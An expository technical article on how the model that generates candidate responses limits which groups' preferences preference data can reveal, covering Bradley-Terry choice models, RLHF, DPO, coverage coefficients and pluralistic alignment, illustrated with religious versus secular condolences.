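# How the Model That Writes the Responses Limits Which Groups' Preferences Can Be Learned

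## How preference data is made

Preference data records the choices that people, or models standing in for people, make between responses to the same prompt. Developers use it to tune a language model after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work after pre-training into three parts: instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning deals with style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. It therefore strongly affects how a model answers questions with no single right answer.

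In most projects a language model also writes the responses that people choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one, such as that healing takes time. If the model writes almost only secular answers, annotators choose between two secular answers, and their choices don't show whether they would have preferred a religious one. Recruiting more annotators who are religious does not help, because they see the same responses. The example is hypothetical, but the researchers found that 21 language models answer everyday prompts in much the same way.

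### From the prompt to the candidate set

A comparison begins with a prompt, x. For Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from five countries, Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. They asked annotators to write about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and had a model draft 1,146 English prompts, which translators put into four other languages.

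The generator is the model, or mix of models, that writes the responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the symbol μ for it, where μ(y | x) is the probability that the generator writes response y to prompt x. The candidate set is the set of responses an annotator sees for one prompt, usually two to four.

Most projects fill the candidate set by running a language model several times independently on the same prompt, using temperature sampling. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at one it samples from the unaltered probabilities.

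When candidate responses come from independent runs, rare answers are usually missing. If the generator gives the bereaved user a religious answer once in a hundred times, about 96 of every 100 sets of four candidates will contain no religious answer (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). Choosing words at random also does not guarantee that the responses will differ in substance. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from GPT-4o at temperature one to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

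The generator is often the model that the developer wants to tune. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt from the Cantonese reasoning model itself, at temperature 0.7. Other developers use responses from several models. The open dataset behind the model Tülu 3 contains responses from more than twenty.

### The annotator's choice

The annotator picks the response they prefer. Many projects give annotators a rubric, but Zhang and colleagues told theirs to go by personal opinion alone and ignore what the company or other people might value. Each choice produces one or more comparison pairs. A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Picking one response out of four gives three pairs, because the preferred response is paired with each of the others.

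The annotator is often a model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the responses of the Cantonese model, whose developers lacked the resources to collect any human choices. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which searches preference data for the origin of a stylistic habit, gives the sizes of four open datasets. The two with human choices hold about 7,000 and 22,000 pairs, and the two with model judges hold 61,000 and 270,000. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3 were labeled without judging individual responses. In those pairs, a response from the model Qwen 3 32B counts as the better one and a response from a much smaller model as the worse. A model judge may well have biases that a human annotator would not, but neither can choose a response that the generator did not write.

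Choices become usable for training through an assumption about how people make them. Each response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how much people like it, and the chance of a choice depends on the two rewards. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

People pick the response with the higher reward more often, and a wider gap makes them more likely to pick it. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Choices therefore show only how good a response is relative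 to those annotators compared it with, not how good it is in itself.

A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to the comparison pairs so that winners score higher than losers. They usually start from the language model itself and add a last layer that outputs a single number. If y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser, the fitting minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

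where σ is the logistic function, which converts a gap in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability. The finished reward model gives a score to any text whatever, including kinds of response that no annotator ever compared. For those the score is an extrapolation.

### Tuning the model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the scores. Researchers call the model a policy, π, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response. The policy should maximise

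J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the average reward of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which tuning started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses, measures how far the policy has moved. The penalty is β times this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

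The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Take the bereaved user again. Let the reference policy give a religious answer 1 time in 100, and let religious answers have a reward 2 higher than secular ones. With β = 1, the best policy gives a religious answer about 7 times in 100. With β = 0.5 it does so about 36 times, and with β = 0.1 nearly always. So the starting model weighs on the outcome even when the developer knows the reward exactly. Whether the data could have revealed that reward is a separate matter. The two are easy to confuse, because the generator and the reference policy are often the same model.

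Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so the term cancels. What remains is a probability of choice that depends on the policy alone, and the developer can fit the policy to the pairs directly by minimising the average of

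−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Each step of this training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate responses during tuning, and it is in current use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction tuning followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning, for a family of Japanese and English models.

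### Offline and online collection

Offline preference data is a set of comparisons collected once, before training, and held fixed. DPO in its basic form uses only this data. Song and colleagues prove that such methods need better coverage than RLHF does, meaning the responses in the data must more closely match those a good policy would give.

"Online" can describe how a model is trained or how preference data is collected. Song and colleagues classify RLHF as an online method because the model writes fresh responses during training. A reward model trained on the fixed comparisons scores these responses, so no person judges them. In online collection, by contrast, annotators compare responses from the model as it changes. Lambert describes the need for preference data on the trained model's own outputs, which practitioners call on-policy data. Community Alignment is an offline dataset, and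 Zhang and colleagues leave the online collection of users' choices to future work.

Preference data collected online still depends on the generator, which in this case is the current policy. If that policy almost never writes religious condolences, annotators will see few of them.

### Groups and their rewards

All of these formulas use one reward for everybody. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) represents disagreement by dividing the population into groups, each with its own choice probabilities. In the notation used here, each group g has a reward r_g, and a member of the group prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r_g(x, y₁) − r_g(x, y₂)). The best policy for group g is the one that maximises J with r_g in place of r.

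A dataset that pools the groups records a weighted average of their choices. Suppose 30% of annotators belong to a group that picks the religious condolence 88% of the time, and the other 70% pick it 12% of the time. In the pooled data, it is picked about 35% of the time, so a single reward model fitted to that data ranks the secular answer higher. Chakraborty and colleagues produced this effect with film reviews, where the majority favoured positive sentiment and the minority favoured brevity. The model they tuned on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it brief. They also proved that the error for a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

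The natural remedy for averaging is to learn a separate reward for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), for instance, assumes that groups share a set of underlying traits but weight them differently, and learns each group's weights from that group's own comparisons. This removes the averaging, but the learned rewards still depend on which responses the generator produced. If religious annotators saw only secular condolences, the gap between r_g for a religious answer and r_g for a secular one affected none of their choices, so learning from those choices separately cannot recover it.

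### What pluralistic alignment aims at

Researchers want group rewards mostly for the sake of pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that serve people with differing values instead of fitting an average of them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views, so that the bereaved user might read both a religious and a secular thought.
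- Steerable pluralism means following a specified view faithfully, so that a user who asks for religious comfort receives it.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each kind of answer as often as a stated population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that none of these targets is complete until someone says whose preferences count. It gives the example of two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the population average of 50% exactly, but is badly wrong about both groups.

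Zhang and colleagues argue that every strategy for pluralistic alignment depends on first being able to learn differing preferences. This includes steering, even though a model can often write a decent religious condolence when a user asks for one, because only religious users' choices can show whether they like that condolence and which of several they like best. Those users can choose only among responses that some generator wrote. The generator may leave out, or nearly leave out, the responses a group would prefer. Even when nothing is missing, the mix of responses it supplies can skew what is learned about each group.

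## What a dataset must contain before a preference can be learned from it

Suppose for now that everyone shares a single reward, r*. A developer has a fixed set of comparison pairs, with responses from a generator μ, and wants a policy close to the best one, π*. Researchers have two ways of working out what the pairs must contain. Those who study reinforcement learning compare how often the generator writes a response with how often a good policy would give it, while those who study paired comparisons look at the features in which the two responses in a pair differ.

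### Coverage

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest ratio between its probabilities and the generator's:

C(π) = max over x, y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

with 0/0 counted as 0. A high coefficient means that the policy often gives some response that the data rarely contains. This matters because a developer can check a reward model only on responses like those in the data. If the average squared error there is ε, the average squared error on the policy's own responses can be as high as C(π) · ε.

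In the earlier example of the bereaved user, the reference policy gave a religious answer 1 time in 100 and the best policy, with β = 1, gave one 7 times in 100. If the reference policy is also the generator, and there are only two possible responses, one religious and one secular, the best policy's coefficient is 7. Theorists work with three conditions, which differ in how many policies the data has to cover:

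| Condition | Policies the data must cover | Coefficient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every possible policy | 100, because one policy always gives the religious answer |
| Local coverage | Every policy within a set KL distance of the reference policy | 22, for a distance of 0.5 |
| Single-policy coverage | The best policy only | 7 |

Global coverage is a very strong requirement. One possible policy always gives the generator's least likely response, so the global coefficient, C_glo, is one divided by the probability that the generator assigns to that response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰⁰. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls the condition "extremely hard to satisfy in practice".

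Local coverage is easier to achieve, but it can still be difficult. Song and colleagues point out that a finite KL divergence guarantees a finite ratio, though the ratio can be exponentially large. For example, a policy within a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy may give a response 1 time in 10 when the reference policy gives it 1 time in 220,000. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, so a single enormous ratio adds little to it.

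### How coverage limits the loss from DPO

Song and colleagues prove their theorems for the case in which the reference policy is also the generator. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that r* lies within fixed limits. A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, r̂, which follows from putting π_dpo in place of π* in DPO's formula for the reward. The researchers assume that its mean squared error, on responses from the reference policy, is at most ε. They call this a strong assumption, since comparisons leave the reward open up to a constant for each prompt, and training can at best get the gaps right. The theorem below holds even if only the gaps are accurate. Under global coverage,

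J(π*) − J(π_dpo) = O(C_glo · √ε)

The proof takes three steps.

1. The DPO policy is exactly the best policy for r̂. If it does worse than π* under the true reward, errors in r̂ must account for the whole shortfall. The loss is therefore at most the average error in the gap between two responses, y₁ from π* and y₂ from π_dpo.
2. An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so the root mean squared error in the gap also limits the loss.
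3. The developer knows this squared error only for pairs in which both responses come from π_ref. Drawing y₁ from π* instead multiplies it by at most C_glo, and drawing y₂ from π_dpo does so again. The root of C_glo² is C_glo.

For a fixed class of reward functions, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons. If C_glo is ten times as large, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The third step also shows that covering π* alone is not enough here, because the response y₂ comes from the trained policy and nothing in DPO's loss keeps that policy near the data.

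### A policy that fits the data and still fails

In Proposition 4.1, Song and colleagues examine what happens without global coverage, using a case with one prompt and three responses, where the reference policy gives only y₁ and y₂. If, for example, it gives each of them half the time and their rewards are equal, the best policy also gives each half the time and never gives y₃.

Now lower the implicit reward of both y₁ and y₂ by √ε. The policy with those implicit rewards has

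π(y₁) = π*(y₁) · exp(−√ε/β) and π(y₂) = π*(y₂) · exp(−√ε/β)

Its mean squared error is exactly ε, so it meets the accuracy assumption. But the two probabilities add to less than one, and y₃ must get the remainder, which is 9.5% when ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1. Because the reference policy never produces y₃, the KL penalty is infinite and J(π) = −∞.

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), and this change shrinks both by the same factor. The policy therefore has exactly the same loss as π*, however many comparisons the developer collects. A policy that gives y₃ 99 times in 100 and splits the rest equally also has the same loss. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), an offline method that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one, and their result holds even when training reaches the exact minimum.

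The infinite loss is partly an artefact. It comes from the penalty, regardless of how much people might like y₃, and it requires the reference policy to give y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in ten billion, the penalty in this example would be about 0.19. The proposition also shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training will find it. But in real models too, DPO's loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data.

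Some experimental evidence supports this. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh responses from the policy being trained, without collecting any new choices. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. They did not vary the coverage of the data, so the experiment tests the remedy more than the theorem. The method still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of the difference.

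### Why reinforcement learning needs less coverage

In RLHF, r̂ is a separate reward model, and the best policy for it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its score. A response with a reference probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever finite score it receives. This rules out the bad policy in the construction above.

Song and colleagues also assume that every learned score lies between −R′ and R′. The log ratio of the tuned policy to the reference policy is then at most 2R′/β, and so is the KL divergence. The same three steps give a loss of order C_local · √ε, where C_local is the local coefficient for a KL distance of 2R′/β.

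The limit on the scores is a mild assumption, because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during training. The guarantee's usefulness depends much more on β. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, the tuned policy can produce a given response at most 7.4 times as often as the reference policy. With β = 0.1 the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million times, so a weak penalty can leave the guarantee finite but too loose to be of practical use.

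Suppose y₃, the religious condolence that the user would have liked best, has a reference probability of zero. RLHF never produces it, but neither does π*, because both multiply the reference probability. Leaving out y₃ therefore causes no loss under the objective J, and the tuned policy counts as near-optimal. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) give the reason in their definition of coverage in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Responses with a reference probability of zero do not affect the coefficient, so a model that never writes religious condolences can have excellent coverage by this measure.

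The coefficient reflects the omission when the generator and the reference policy are different models. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats this case and requires the generator to cover anything the reference policy might do in situations the best policy encounters. Suppose a developer tunes a new model on comparisons between responses from older ones. The new model, which is the reference policy, gives a religious condolence 1 time in 100, and the best policy gives one 7 times in 100. The older models, which are the generator, never gave one, so the coefficient is infinite.

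### Covering only the best policy

A method can work with single-policy coverage if it discounts its estimates where data is scarce, an approach called pessimism. The algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) first fits a reward function to the comparisons, then keeps every other reward function that explains the choices nearly as well. It picks the policy whose lowest score across these functions is highest. A policy that relies on rarely sampled responses does badly by this measure, because the functions disagree widely about those responses.

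That step scores each policy by its value minus the value of a fixed reference distribution. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

To come within a loss of δ of a target policy, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

C · κ² · log(size of the reward class) / δ²

where C is at most the largest ratio between the target policy and the generator. The true reward must be among the candidate functions, and all candidates must stay within fixed limits. The factor κ comes from the shape of the choice model. If rewards range from 0 to 5, κ is about 150, because choices that almost always go the same way carry little information about the size of the gap. Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound: in the worst case no method can achieve a loss much below √((C − 1)/N). The dependence on coverage is thus a property of the problem and not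 of their algorithm.

They note that the algorithm is computationally hard in general, so it remains unclear whether ordinary methods get the same benefit from the KL penalty. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF does not, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still give some responses vastly more often. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also find the KL penalty too weak to prevent overfitting, but they show that changing one line of DPO gives a guarantee under single-policy coverage. The change adds a χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. A response that the policy gives 1 time in 10 and the reference policy gives once in 220,000 adds about 1 to the KL divergence and about 2,200 to the χ² divergence. DPO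 and IPO in their usual form therefore require global coverage, but learning from offline data does not in itself require it.

Results from 2026 make the price of weak coverage more exact. Ji and colleagues study a pessimistic method with S prompts, A possible responses and n samples. The loss is of order

S · A · C / (β · n) if the penalty is strong, and √(S · A · C / n) if it is weak

and they prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better. In both cases a coefficient twice as large calls for twice as many samples. Their learner observes numerical rewards instead of choices, and it treats every response as unrelated to every other, so the formulas show how the cost grows and cannot predict the size of a real dataset. For methods without pessimism, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) lists two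 kinds of earlier guarantee. One needs coverage of all policies, and the other only coverage by the reference policy, at a cost that can grow exponentially with 1/β. This softens the conjecture of Song and colleagues without overturning it, since an exponential cost is what they feared.

Pessimism protects a developer from acting on bad estimates by avoiding responses the generator seldom wrote. In the method that Ji and colleagues analyse, true rewards run from 0 to 1, but a response that never appears in the data gets an estimate of −1, which ranks it below the worst possible response. If the bereaved user's favourite answer is rare in the data, a pessimistic policy will tend to avoid it.

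### What comparisons can identify

Coverage ratios treat a response as a single item. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a finer account. It describes each response by a list of features, φ(x, y), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θᵀφ(x, y). In a language model, the features are usually the values that the network computes just before its last layer.

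Write zᵢ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i, and pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ) for the chance that the annotator picks the first. The information matrix shows how sharply the likelihood of the observed choices falls as the weights move away from their best values. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

I(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Each pair adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when the annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and falls to about 0.1 when the annotator picks one response 88% of the time. If some direction v has vᵀzᵢ = 0 for every pair, the matrix is zero along v. Moving the weights along v then changes none of the choice probabilities, so the data cannot be used to estimate the weights in that direction.

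Consider condolences with two features, religiosity and warmth. The generator writes only secular ones, and each pair contains a warm response, with features (0, 1), and a plain one, with features (0, 0). The difference is always (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the weight on warmth is 1, annotators pick the warm response 73% of the time, and after n comparisons the information matrix is

n · 0.197 · [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

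The standard error of an estimated weight is one over the square root of the information about that weight. For warmth, the standard error is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000. For religiosity, the information is zero no matter how many comparisons are collected.

Two people can therefore be indistinguishable in this data and want opposite things. Suppose one has weights of 2 on religiosity and 1 on warmth, and the other has −2 and 1. Both pick the warm response 73% of the time. If they were choosing between a plain religious condolence and a warm secular one, the first would choose the religious one 73% of the time and the second 5%. A developer who fits the weights with the usual small penalty on large values will get a weight of zero on religiosity for both people. The zero comes entirely from the penalty, even though it looks like indifference. With a neural network, the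 score for religious responses depends on how the network generalises from other text.

A preference for religious over secular responses can be learned only if the dataset compares the two. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is present in both, so it cancels, and the data contains no information about it. Likewise, if a generator always writes religious condolences, or never does, the data cannot show whether people prefer them. The same problem can occur in a dataset with many responses of both kinds. If prompts that mention a church always get two religious responses and all other prompts get two secular ones, nobody ever chooses between a religious response and a secular one. When each response is treated as a separate item, Zhu and colleagues express the condition as a graph, with a line between any two responses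 that somebody compared. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine every difference in reward.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) connect the two accounts in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* by defining coverage through features. They compare how much the features vary among a target policy's responses with how much they vary among the generator's. In the example at the start of this section, religiosity has a variance of 0.065 under the best policy and 0.0099 under the generator, which gives a coefficient of 6.5 instead of 7. The two coefficients can differ far more when there are many responses and few features, because a response that never appears may consist of features that other pairs have already tested. This is the theoretical basis for hoping that a reward model can extrapolate. It doesn't help when the missing feature is the one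 that matters, because the coefficient is infinite under either definition if religiosity never varies in the data.

### Rare responses and absent ones

In a small dataset, a rare kind of response is hard to tell from an absent one, but the two call for different remedies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* gives the standard result for offline learning from observed rewards. If the single-policy coefficient is finite, a learner can get as close as desired to the best policy, and the number of samples it needs is proportional to the coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the policy that produced the data.

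The useful size of a comparison dataset is its number of informative pairs, meaning pairs whose two responses differ on the value in question. Suppose the generator gives a religious condolence 1 time in 100. Out of 10,000 pairs drawn independently, about 198 contain one religious and one secular answer. If the two answers in each of these pairs are equally warm and the weight on religiosity is 2, the standard error of that weight is 0.22. The 10,000 comparisons therefore estimate the weight on religiosity as precisely as 100 comparisons estimated the weight on warmth.

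At lower rates, a rare answer is in practice no different from an absent one. If the generator gives a religious answer once in 10,000 times, the same dataset contains about two informative pairs, and the standard error is as large as the weight. At a rate of once in 100,000, there is an 82% chance that the dataset contains none. Language models assign some probability to every string of tokens, so exactly zero support is unusual unless the developer samples at temperature zero or discards the least likely tokens at each step.

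Rare responses also pose a risk that absent ones do not, because a fit may rest on one or two noisy choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which all comparisons but one test the same feature. The remaining comparison tests a feature that people dislike, with a true weight of −1. Because choices are noisy, the annotator has a 27% chance of picking the response with the disliked feature. When that happens, ordinary fitting gives the feature a positive weight, and the resulting policy may choose a response that is worse by one unit of reward. Adding more comparisons never brings the expected loss below 0.1, because they all test the other feature. A pessimistic method avoids this error.

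Standard measures of accuracy can miss such mistakes. Song and colleagues describe a reward model that scores every response correctly except one, which has a reference probability of 1/n⁴ and a score that is too high by n. As n grows, the mean squared error of 1/n² becomes negligible, while the damage to the policy becomes arbitrarily large. With n = 10, the response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the mean squared error is only 0.01. If all responses are equally good and β = 1, the tuned policy gives that response about 69 times in 100.

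Collecting new choices during training reduces the number of comparisons needed when coverage is weak, provided that the generator initially writes the rare response often enough. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs on the order of C/δ² comparisons to reach an error of δ. If annotators also judge responses from each updated policy, the learner needs on the order of C · log(1/δ). For δ = 0.01, that is roughly 5C instead of 10,000C, leaving constants aside. Both formulas include the coefficient C because the first round still has to produce some informative pairs. In the worst cases that Kim and colleagues cite, the initial policy is unlikely to write the best response even once, and every learner, online or offline, needs about C samples before it can begin to improve. For this reason, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference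 Optimization for Alignment*, combine an existing dataset with newly labelled responses and add a term to the training objective that encourages the policy to write responses different from those it has already sampled.

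## Why one dataset can cover one group well and another badly

Groups with different rewards have different best policies, and a dataset that covers one of these policies well may cover another badly. The best policy for group g is the earlier solution with that group's own reward:

π*_g(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_g(x, y)/β) / Z_g(x)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes a policy of this form as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Every group tilts the same starting model, each in its own direction. The group coverage ratio is the coverage coefficient of the resulting policy:

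C_g = max over x, y of π*_g(y | x) / μ(y | x)

All annotators see responses from the same generator, so μ is the same for every group. C_g can therefore differ between groups only because their best policies would generate different responses.

### The ratio for two groups

In a simplified version of the bereaved user's example, every response is either religious or secular. The generator, which is also the reference policy, gives a religious answer with probability 0.04. Religious users value a religious answer 4β more than a secular one, and secular users have the opposite preference, equally strong. These numbers are illustrative, but 0.04 is plausible because it would put a religious answer in about 15% of candidate sets of four, and Zhang and colleagues found a response expressing traditional values in an average of 15% of such sets.

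If a group's preferred kind has probability p under the generator, its share under the group's best policy is p·e⁴/(p·e⁴ + 1 − p). Dividing by p gives the ratio:

C_g = e⁴ / (p·e⁴ + 1 − p)

For religious users, p = 0.04 and the ratio is 54.6/3.14, or about 17.4. For secular users, p = 0.96 and the ratio is 54.6/52.5, or about 1.04. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues needs comparisons in proportion to the coefficient, so religious users would have to supply about 17 times as many as secular users for the same guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a real dataset may do better.

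The ratio also depends on how strongly a group holds its preference:

| Reward advantage of the preferred kind | Ratio, religious users | Share under their best policy | Ratio, secular users | Share under their best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1β | 2.5 | 10% | 1.03 | 98.5% |
| 2β | 5.9 | 24% | 1.04 | 99.4% |
| 4β | 17.4 | 69% | 1.04 | 99.9% |
| 8β | 24.8 | 99% | 1.04 | over 99.9% |

For religious users, the ratio approaches 1/0.04 = 25 as their preference grows stronger. For secular users, it never exceeds 1/0.96, or about 1.04, so their coverage is good however strong their preference is. A group with no preference between the two kinds has a ratio of exactly 1.

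This difference appears only under single-policy coverage. Global coverage, which Song and colleagues show DPO needs, has a coefficient of at least 25 here for both groups, because it is measured over policies that include one that always gives the religious answer.

### The pull of the KL penalty

The shares in the table also reflect the pull of the reference policy described earlier, which does not depend on the data. At an advantage of 4β, the two groups' preferences are equally strong, yet even a developer who knew both rewards perfectly would give religious users a religious answer only 69% of the time and secular users a secular answer 99.9% of the time. If the reference policy gave each kind of answer half the time, both groups would get their preferred kind 98.2% of the time.

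Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this pull in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that, for two responses, the tuned policy's probability of each is proportional to the reference policy's probability multiplied by the probability that the reward alone would produce. In the example, the two products are 0.04 × 0.982 and 0.96 × 0.018, and the first is 69% of their sum. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same general family does not remove the pull. They call the extreme case, in which the reference probability is zero, preference collapse.

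They also looked for lopsided reference probabilities in two real models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two responses to the same prompt, the reference model often gave one of them almost all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this, because the probability of a longer response is the product of more token probabilities. A lopsided split between two particular texts is therefore weak evidence about values. A kind of response, such as "religious", includes many texts, and their total probability is what matters for a group.

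Xiao and colleagues propose a penalty that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the reference policy. In their experiments it reduced the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But staying close to the reference policy also keeps the text natural. The plain version of their method gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty, so its text was largely meaningless. The version they recommend therefore keeps the usual penalty for responses that are too improbable under the reference policy, and these may well include a poorly served group's favourite responses.

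The pull and the lack of coverage need different remedies, because collecting more comparisons doesn't weaken the pull and changing the penalty adds no information about what people prefer. Loosening the penalty can even make the coverage ratio worse. Suppose the developer halves β while the reward gap stays the same, so that an advantage of 4β becomes 8β. The best policy for religious users then gives a religious answer 99% of the time instead of 69%, but it is further from the data, so the ratio rises from 17.4 to 24.8.

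In DPO, both problems affect the same responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small.

### Annotator share and response share

How much a dataset can teach about a group's preference depends on its informative pairs. If the group judges a share a of N pairs, and the generator draws the two responses independently, the expected number is

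N · a · 2p(1 − p)

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs where religious users judge 10% and p = 0.04, only 7.68% of their 1,000 pairs, or about 77, contain one religious and one secular answer. Recruiting twice as many religious annotators, so that they judge 2,000 pairs, raises this number to about 154. Keeping the original annotators and raising p to 0.2 increases it to 320. If p is zero, none of the pairs contain both kinds of answer, however many annotators are recruited.

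| Pairs the group judges | p = 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 77 | 320 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 40 | 154 | 640 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 198 | 768 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Raising the rate of informative pairs from 0.04 to 0.2 adds slightly more of them than quadrupling the number of religious annotators would. At a rate of 0.01, there would be fewer than 320 informative pairs even if religious annotators judged the whole dataset.

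The preference model in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) shows why the two shares multiply. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x describes the person, φ describes the response, and the matrix Θ has one entry for each combination of a personal trait and a response feature. The entry for "religious person, religious response" affects a choice only if the person is religious and the two responses differ in religiosity. Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with who gives the feedback, as when a developer collects it from college students and then deploys the model to preschool children. But the same entry of Θ also can't be learned if the dataset includes religious people but its paired responses don't differ in religiosity.

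Whether 77 pairs are enough depends on how simple the preference is. With β = 0.5, an advantage of 4β is a reward gap of 2, so religious users pick the religious answer 88% of the time. If the preference is a single number, 77 informative pairs estimate it with a standard error of 0.35. The gap of 2 is almost six standard errors, so its direction is clear. But people may want religion in a condolence and not in a travel plan. If the 77 pairs are spread over twenty topics and each topic needs its own estimate, each estimate uses about four pairs and has a standard error of about 1.6. Real reward models also have many more weights to fit. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, had 4,096 units in its last layer, according to Lee and colleagues.

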